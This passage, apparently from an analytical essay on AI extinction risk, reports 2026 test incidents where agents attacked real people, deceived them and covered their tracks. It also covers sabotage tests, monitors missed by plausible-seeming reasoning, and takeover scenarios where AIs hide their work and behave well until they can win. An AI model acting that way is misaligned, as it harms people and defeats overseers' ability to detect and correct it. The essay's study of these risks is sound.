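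Each of them is partly right. Even if AI improves slowly, at some point an AI will be able to seize power for the first time, and one that behaved well only because it expected to fail might then change its behaviour. So there can be a dangerous threshold without a sudden jump, and the book's warning does not depend on fast takeoff. But slow progress would give people years of experience with systems just below the threshold, including some that tried to seize power too early and failed. It would be hard to remain nearly certain of extinction in that case, so the book's confidence does depend on something like fast takeoff.

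### How AI systems misbehaved in 2026

The most striking evidence from real systems comes from a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

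The agent that attacked the software project did so to solve the challenge. It first researched the project's maintainers, and when somebody questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or not to, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI says this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

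Follow-up experiments make confusion a less likely explanation for the attacks. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the institute restarted the model from a summary of its work, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked whether the attack would be harmful, the model often answered that it would, yet in other runs it attacked anyway. It tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated and never made the opposite mistake, which suggests that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

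This is some evidence against the hope that a clever enough AI will behave well once it understands right and wrong. Mythos 5 could describe what was wrong with the attack, but this did not stop it. It also behaved quite unlike Grace's tidying machine, since it kept looking for new ways to reach its objective, some of which involved other people.

Even so, the incident does not show a settled aim to seize power. An AI with that aim would seek power across many unrelated tasks, sometimes at the expense of the task itself. These agents used fake accounts and deception to solve the challenge they had been given, and did not try to break out of the secure environment or attack the institute's own systems. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four other incidents, which Anthropic (2026) similarly blamed on biased reasoning and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.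 This is only partly reassuring, because Mickey's broom was not seeking power either. The same recklessness could be very dangerous in a much more capable AI with a much bigger task.

The behaviour also varied widely between models. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

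This spread is evidence against the idea that present methods inevitably produce a high rate of misconduct. It does not show that the best-behaved models have the right goals, because a model could behave well only because it detected a test. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also described the situation as a test more often.

Researchers have looked more directly for AI that works against its makers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models and found no confirmed case of one sabotaging research. In later tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and more often produced output that misrepresented its reasoning. The newer Opus 4.7 did not show the same problems. AISI warns that it tried only a limited number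 of scenarios, and that the models may have behaved differently because they detected that they were being observed.

Monitoring an AI while it works might catch what such tests miss, but the AI's faulty reasoning could mislead the monitor. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the attack in the July incident. But according to The Indian Express, it also acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

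## Must the argument say how humanity would be killed?

Many people who hear warnings of extinction ask how an AI with dangerous goals would defeat humanity, and they regard a warning as empty if it doesn't describe a workable method. *Contra EY*, a reply posted on LessWrong a week after *AGI Ruin*, objects that Yudkowsky "doesn't find the question of how exactly AGI will destroy humanity too interesting". The usual answer is that people don't need to know a much stronger opponent's plan to expect to lose to it.

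An intelligent enemy can choose its method after looking at the defences, so defenders may have good reason to expect an attack without knowing what form it will take. By contrast, an engineer who says a bridge will collapse should be able to point to the weak part, because no opponent is choosing how the bridge fails. Some writers also leave out details because a workable plan would be dangerous to publish.

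### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares make the comparison with chess in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Only someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, could predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but people can be more confident that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

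Elo ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. titotal, the critic of diamondoid nanomachines, is an amateur chess player rated about 1,100, and an older version of the chess engine Stockfish is rated about 3,549. That gap gives titotal roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of winning.

People can be confident that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves because it has already beaten strong players many times. No superintelligence has ever fought humanity, so a prediction that one would win has to rest on something other than past results.

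The chess analogy also works only if greater intelligence would be an advantage in a conflict with humanity, as it is in chess. In some tasks, more intelligence eventually stops helping. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. And no amount of intelligence would let a machine predict today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, because tiny errors in the measurements grow too quickly.

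That assumption is plausible. The real world offers far more strategies than chess, and titotal accepts that secrets, betrayals and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. Chess players also both know the rules and know that they are playing, whereas an AI might discover a weapon that people did not know was possible, or prepare for years before anyone realised there was a conflict.

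But fixed rules also help the chess program, because they let it practise against itself millions of times until it rarely makes a mistake. An AI can't practise conquering the world this way. It could run simulations, but they would leave out whatever the AI and its designers didn't know about people, and a failed attempt in the real world would alert everyone.

### How large a handicap people would need

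Chess games also start with equal forces. An AI that had just escaped from its makers would have almost nothing, while people would have all the power stations, factories and armies. Chess players can imitate this imbalance by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. When titotal tried this against Stockfish, the program lost nine games out of ten without its queen, and about half without its two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once.

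*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes a similar calculation for AlphaZero, a chess AI rated about 3,500. The post estimates that losing its queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

Later results make this less reassuring. Ordinary chess programs have little or no practice at starting with pieces missing, but the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, have trained versions to do this. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025), a post on a chess forum, reports three matches between these versions and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura only drew the match in which Leela started without a queen. He lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook and 14 to 2 when it started without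 a knight.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a person now has to be nearly as good as an international master, one rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the chess program when it starts without its queen. In a challenge the next year, Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. The project's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against several international masters and a grandmaster.

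These were fast games, and a handicap seems to help people more when they have longer to think. So the advantage people need depends on how well the AI has prepared for an unequal fight and on how much time they have to respond. titotal's main point still holds, because no program with only a king and three pawns could beat a competent player. But nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with AI. The balance might also shift during the conflict, because people, unlike chess pieces, can be hired or deceived into helping the other side, and companies might put an AI in charge of factories because it was useful.

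People can therefore reasonably expect to lose to a superintelligence that already controls much of the economy, even without knowing its plan. If the AI starts with only an internet connection, anyone warning of this outcome needs to explain how the AI would catch up.

### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's story of emailed DNA sequences and diamondoid bacteria is an attempt to explain how humanity would be killed. He offers it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and he chose nanotechnology because he believes detailed analysis has already shown it to be physically attainable.

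Refuting the story would not refute his general claim. If someone says a skilled burglar could get into a house, perhaps through the kitchen window, barring that window doesn't make the house safe. Later events have also weakened some objections to particular steps. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He heard this less often after an AI called AlphaFold 2 became very good at predicting their structures.

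But an example can serve as a lower bound only if it is possible. Experiments have not yet shown whether molecular machines can build a factory, so the story is only a guess at the minimum a superintelligence could do. If the story turned out to be impossible, the general claim might still be true, but it would need other support.

In the story, nanotechnology both kills people and replaces the human economy, which the AI would otherwise still need. Critics often overlook the second role. Yudkowsky has rejected a pandemic as a substitute because it wouldn't replace the economy.

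*One does not simply replace the humans*, a LessWrong post, disputes this part of the story. Each tiny machine would have far too little computing power to run the AI, so the AI would have to stay on ordinary computers and control the factory from there. The person who mixed the proteins might therefore also have to connect the result to the internet. A designer might avoid that by building the instructions into the machines, but the machines would then have to handle every unexpected problem without the AI's help. Until the machines could also make computers and generate electricity, the AI would depend on human industry.

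Other readers on LessWrong thought the example did more harm than good. *For FAI*, a 2013 post by someone who had worked in materials science, complains that seeing "all the physics swept under the rug" made the subject look like the work of cranks. The writer was already convinced that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. Adding nanotechnology made the story more vivid but less probable, since a takeover that involves nanotechnology can't be more likely than a takeover of any kind.

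One commenter answered that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use. That answers the point about probability, because an example does not make a general claim less likely, but it doesn't answer the point about credibility. A chemist who is told about diamondoid bacteria will judge the rest of the argument by the part a chemist can check. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have accepted something like this by 2025, when they kept atomically precise manufacturing out of their book's takeover story.

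### Takeover by numbers

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) does without nanotechnology and superintelligence. It assumes that AI can do the same intellectual work as people, and that for some reason the AI systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky then asks how many there would be. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that had just trained one could use the same computers to run a large number of copies:

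copies running for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI system. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

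Karnofsky argues that the AIs would need somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. They could get this by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property, or by doing their own work on a company's computers while appearing to do the company's. He says they would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning, like people who quietly oppose a government before a revolution.

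The calculation is useful because it turns a vague fear of superior intelligence into a claim people can check, and it shows where the argument could fail. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be a tenth as many copies. The assumption that the AIs would cooperate matters more. Hundreds of millions of AIs would be much easier to resist if they distrusted one another or mostly did what their owners wanted. A conspiracy that large would also give people many chances to discover it. Karnofsky leaves the AIs' motives for other essays, so this one only supports the claim that they could win if they all tried.

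### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a scenario in which no AI needs to attack anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

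If AI did most of the work, these institutions would no longer need to keep people well off. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A state that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the worse case, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford food, which could lead to extinction even if no AI intended to kill anyone.

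Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out resistance. They contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow the process down, as if people would not organise to protect their society. Jedlička compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

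The objection weakens the claim that the decline would happen by default, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. That depends largely on timing. Workers can strike while companies need them, but a strike would achieve little once machines do their jobs. Jedlička therefore has a better case than Kulveit and colleagues only if people notice the problem early.

### Five answers to "But how?"

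Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote their paper because people in policy debates kept asking "But how?". They sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed by who, if anyone, intends the killing, and illustrate each type with a short story:

- **Nobody.** Robots become the main workers, consumers and voters. Farms give way to solar panels, and most people starve.
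- **States.** Countries program their drones to retaliate automatically, and a minor clash grows into a war that their leaders cannot stop.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies that can defend themselves end up fighting governments.
- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity to die rehearses an attack in simulated worlds.
- **AI.** AI systems seize power with the help of human supporters, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then use the living world as raw material.

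This list covers every possible scenario, but only because of how Critch and Tsimerman define the categories. Any mass killing is either intentional or not, and any intention belongs to someone. The list therefore doesn't show how likely the scenarios are. The stories also rely on big social changes, such as robots winning legal rights, happening within a few years. They do show that it is possible to describe how humanity would be killed, and that preventing misaligned AI would block only some of the routes.

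### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Few researchers have tested such routes against the size and spread of the human population. A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to do so in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". People seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The researchers did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. They examined three threats:

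| Threat | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even if an AI launched every warhead, some people would probably survive |
| Pandemics | Plausibly | An AI could cause enormous loss of life, but would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly through deliberate use of stronger greenhouse gases | People could move to cooler places as ordinary warming continued, but might have nowhere to go in the extreme case |

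The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further work after society began to collapse.

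Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

However, the findings are less reassuring than this summary. Two of the three threats might cause extinction if an AI met all the conditions, and Vermeer accepts that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The original hypothesis holds only if "conclusively" is read strictly, and few people who warn about AI claim that any particular scenario is conclusive.

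Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. This is a judgement about values and probabilities, which a study of whether an AI could kill everyone can't settle. Someone who might agree with Vermeer if they thought the chance of extinction was one in a million would probably disagree if they thought it was one in five.

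### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, replied that RAND should have started with how an AI could take control, rather than how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI would likewise need only to break people's ability to resist. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means it chose and take as long as it needed.

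The Observatory also asks why a future AI would restrict itself to the three threats that RAND chose. A reader objected that an AI would have only a limited set of tools, and that a critic of RAND should name a strategy the study missed. That is reasonable to ask of someone who claims to know that another strategy exists, but RAND's findings on three threats can't rule out others.

The point about control seriously weakens RAND's case. An AI in charge of the world would already control the physical systems, would no longer need to hide, and could take decades to build an economy that ran without people. These advantages would meet the last three of RAND's conditions, or at least make them much easier to meet. People in an isolated village might survive a pandemic, but they probably wouldn't survive a patient enemy that controlled everything else.

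The reply leaves two gaps, though. First, an AI has unlimited time only if its control is permanent. The Germans controlled the Netherlands with a large army and the cooperation of Dutch officials, but they lost it five years later because other countries were still fighting. Second, the AI needs a reason to kill people who can no longer threaten it. Competition for land and energy might provide one, but an AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them some of both.

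These gaps matter less to people who share Carlsmith's view that humanity's permanent loss of power is itself an existential catastrophe. They still have to explain how an AI would gain control and why people could never take it back, but not how anyone would die.

### From collapse to extinction

Public discussion often treats these outcomes as the same. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that by "doom" some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. In answer to its headline, the article lists cyberattacks on infrastructure, new weapons and AI that resists shutdown. Any of these could be terrible, but the article does not explain how they would kill the last survivors.

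*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and loss of human influence. A global disaster does not automatically lead to collapse, or collapse to extinction. An argument that humanity would go extinct has to show why attempts to stop the disaster would fail and why no group of people would survive or adapt. An argument that collapse would be irreversible needs separate evidence that survivors could never rebuild, since a society that has not recovered after a century might still recover later.

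The paper also gives a formula that keeps disasters apart from permanent outcomes. If *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after an AI catastrophe, then

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 90%. The catastrophe contributes only 1 percentage point to the risk of a permanent outcome. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total risk is 4%, and three-quarters of it doesn't require anyone to be killed.

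*Q* could be high because so many people live in so many places. RAND's team calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Critch and Tsimerman's use of the word "omnicide" has a weakness here, because it covers the death of almost everyone as well as the death of everyone. Their stories about states and institutions both end with some people alive. Even so, *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and that some natural disasters of the distant past might wipe people out if they happened now.

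Collapse would also endanger an AI that still depended on human industry, since its computers might shut down while hundreds of thousands of people remained alive. An AI with its own mines, power stations and chip factories could keep hunting for survivors. The risk of extinction therefore depends more on how soon machines could run an economy without people than on which weapon an AI would choose.

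## How to judge a chain of uncertain steps

Most arguments about these risks have several steps, all of them uncertain. A reader can find each step fairly plausible and still not know what to think of the conclusion. The usual remedy is to put a probability on each step and multiply, which is correct in principle but easy to get badly wrong.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The table shows the original numbers from April 2021, then what happens if every number except the last is ten percentage points lower or higher.

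| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that can plan is feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Unsafe AI does enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
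| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 2%** | **about 12%** |

Few people could say why the first number should be 65% rather than 75%, but small differences like this, if they all go in the same direction, can more than double the final probability or cut it by almost two-thirds. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10%.

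The numbers are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Raising the two lowest estimates, both 40%, to 60% would more than double the total. One reflects doubt about how hard safety will be in practice, since an AI only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. The other reflects doubt that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to the end of human control. Carlsmith also had doubts about the whole picture, because it seemed "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people Carlsmith discussed it with were already worried.

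Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats the inputs as uncertain. The best estimate is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That describes the uncertainty well, but it could mislead someone who has to decide what to do. If a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, their overall chance of catastrophe is about 10%, even though half the possibilities look almost safe.

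### Steps that depend on one another

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. After Trump had done four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of managing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to show that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early steps had come true.

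The same mistake can badly distort an estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose five things must go wrong, and all of them depend on how well governments and companies handle the danger. There is an even chance that they handle it badly, so that each step goes wrong 90% of the time, or well, so that each goes wrong 10% of the time. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying five of these gives about 3%. But the correct answer is

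½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Multiplying the probabilities still works if we increase the later ones to reflect earlier failures. Once the first step has gone wrong, bad handling is the likely explanation, so the second step has an 82% chance of going wrong. If it does, the third has an 89% chance.

One step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make a permanent loss of control less likely. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects little help from such accidents, because an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone. Soares also predicted that even the coronavirus pandemic would not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, though much smaller disasters, had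 changed policy, but was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. People who agree that the steps are related can therefore disagree about whether one failure makes the next more likely.

Another problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Anyone who gives each of *n* steps about 50% gets a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures and suspected that the method had produced it. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and about 69% with six. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions agree.

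The physicist Michael Nielsen ran into the same difficulty in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which considers a different chain, from human-level AI to a world transformed beyond recognition. He allowed 10% to 90% for each of the first two steps and 20% to 90% for the third, so a "reasonable" total could be anywhere from 0.2% to just over 70%. One reader objected that splitting a step in two, and giving each half the same wide range, would lower the result. Nielsen correctly answered that splitting a step cannot change its probability, but the reader was also right, because splitting it does change people's guesses.

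Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never reason this way. The Silver example is a single forecast, chosen after it had failed. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, commented that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Some stories do need many separate things to happen, such as Carlsmith's example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

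A simple precaution is to estimate the conclusion directly as well and compare that estimate with the product of the steps. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that a group of skilled forecasters gave 1% when asked directly, while their median answers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. The product of a group's medians does not have to equal its direct estimate, but a fivefold gap is a good reason to recheck the steps.

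### Other routes to the same end

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one route to disaster. If every condition is necessary, the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. If any one of several conditions is enough, the disaster must be at least as likely as the most likely one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model, in which every condition is necessary.

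Carlsmith's 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power, and disasters in which no AI seeks power. Refuting one of the six premises would make Carlsmith much less worried, but these other dangers would remain.

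Soares objects that survival also depends on a chain of uncertain steps. In an illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. But the illustration has the same fault that Soares sees in Carlsmith's argument, because people might survive without all three conditions. For example, five years might be enough if the technical problem were very easy.

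People who list many possible disasters can make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes in its title. Suppose a writer lists ten ways an AI could kill everyone and gives each a 5% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a writer lists ten weapons an AI could use, all ten might require the same AI to escape human control first. If that had only a 6% chance, their combined probability could not be more than 6%, however many weapons the writer listed. A long list makes it more credible that an escaped AI would find some method, but it isn't evidence that the AI would escape.

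### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even someone who handles every step correctly may have made a mistake elsewhere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its reasoning is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

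Suppose a dismissal of the risk from AI implies a one in a million chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the dismissal contains a serious flaw and would put the risk at 5% if it did. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the dismissal is wrong, so refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change the result.

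A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They divide mistakes into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave out something important. Or the arithmetic may be wrong, which happens often even when lives depend on it. Studies suggest that hospitals get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

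The other number in the calculation, the risk if the dismissal is flawed, is much harder to estimate. If the reader had put it at one in 100,000 instead of 5%, the total would have stayed close to one in a million. For example, the experiments with single tools disproved the strong form of Smalley's argument against assemblers, but they did not make grey goo likely, because it still required so many other steps. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that a dismissed danger should be taken seriously has to explain why the risk would be substantial if the dismissal were wrong.

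The formula also lowers very high estimates. If extinction is 99% likely when an argument is sound, but the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is about 81%. To remain nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to be extremely confident in their whole argument, not just in each step.

### Three dangers that scientists examined closely

Scientists have examined a few extreme dangers in much more detail. The best known is that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether nitrogen nuclei in hot air could fuse fast enough to keep the reaction going. They deliberately assumed that the nuclei reacted very readily, but still calculated that the air would always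 lose energy as radiation faster than fusion released it.

At the most dangerous temperature the margin was less than a factor of two, and the physicists had little experimental data on the reactions, so they called further work "highly desirable". Physicists had made calculations before the first atomic test, but the report appeared a year after it. By then the test and the two bombs dropped on Japan had provided some direct evidence, though only for explosions of that size.

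Scientists at the same laboratory later made a modelling error, although they were some of the world's best physicists and knew how much was at stake. They predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the scientists understood the theory but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Radioactive fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

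Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three layers of argument. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have created dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

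Cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, so collisions similar to those in the experiment had already happened in nature. Physicists had used an earlier version of this argument for an American collider, but it had a gap. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed the problem and corrected it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion a year.

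*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Geneva collider. Nobody can be that sure of any argument. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low.

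They are right about 10⁻⁴⁰ but less convincing about 0.15%. A mistake in one layer would leave the other two intact, and most mistakes would not make the Earth more likely to disappear. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the earlier argument and still found an extremely low risk.

The third danger is closer to nanotechnology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They worried that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria and natural predators could not eat them, so the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article.

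Experiments support parts of this argument. Chemists have made working mirror-image proteins, immune systems tend to respond weakly to such proteins, and some ordinary bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no mirror-image form. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Researchers have to infer from other organisms how well one would survive in a living body or in soil, because testing this directly could cause the disaster.

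The warning still changed what people did. Kate Adamala, a biologist who co-wrote it, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks and possible limits on research. Deciding how far any limits should reach is harder, because mirror-image molecules that are not alive may be useful in medicine.

### What AI and nanotechnology arguments lack by comparison

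Freitas's calculation of waste heat is the closest thing nanotechnology has to the Los Alamos report. But the Los Alamos physicists could calculate an upper limit on the energy released, while the heat from Freitas's machines could vary a thousandfold depending on their design. Evidence also comes from bacteria, which have been copying themselves for billions of years without turning everything else into bacteria. This offers some reassurance about machines that resemble bacteria, but much less about machines that evolution could never have produced.

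The mirror-bacteria scientists could also start from a known organism and ask what would change if its molecules were reversed, so an immunologist can check their claim about immune systems. The replicator in grey goo arguments exists only in outline, so nobody can check its error rate or energy supply.

AI researchers have plenty of real systems to test, but the danger comes from systems far more capable than any they can safely study. Nature offers only one example of a species that came to dominate the rest through intelligence, so researchers don't have a large set of surviving cases to look at, as physicists did with the stars. Physicists could also assume that nitrogen would behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching, but an AI might recognise a test and behave better until it was over. It might also look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

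Arguments about AI have also rarely had the layers that made the collider analysis strong. A developer might say that its model has good goals, that monitors would catch it if it did not, and that it is too weak to do much harm anyway. These would be separate protections only if they could not all fail for the same reason. A model that could deceive people might defeat both the tests of its goals and the monitors, and a developer that misjudged its model's capabilities could be wrong about all three.

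### Whether science can test the claim

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider whether anyone could do for AI what Giddings and Mangano did for black holes. They study the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. Testing it directly would mean building extremely powerful AI, which nobody should do unless they are already confident that the hypothesis is false, so it has to be studied through theory.

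A model does not have to be realistic in every detail to test an argument, but it has to contain the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute about a rocket. If someone says that it will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the matter. They apply the same reasoning to each step of the argument about AI and conclude that a useful model would need the following:

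- Things that people care about, such as being alive or happy, have to be built up from simpler parts. A game with buttons marked "help" and "harm" would assume away the difficulty of describing them.
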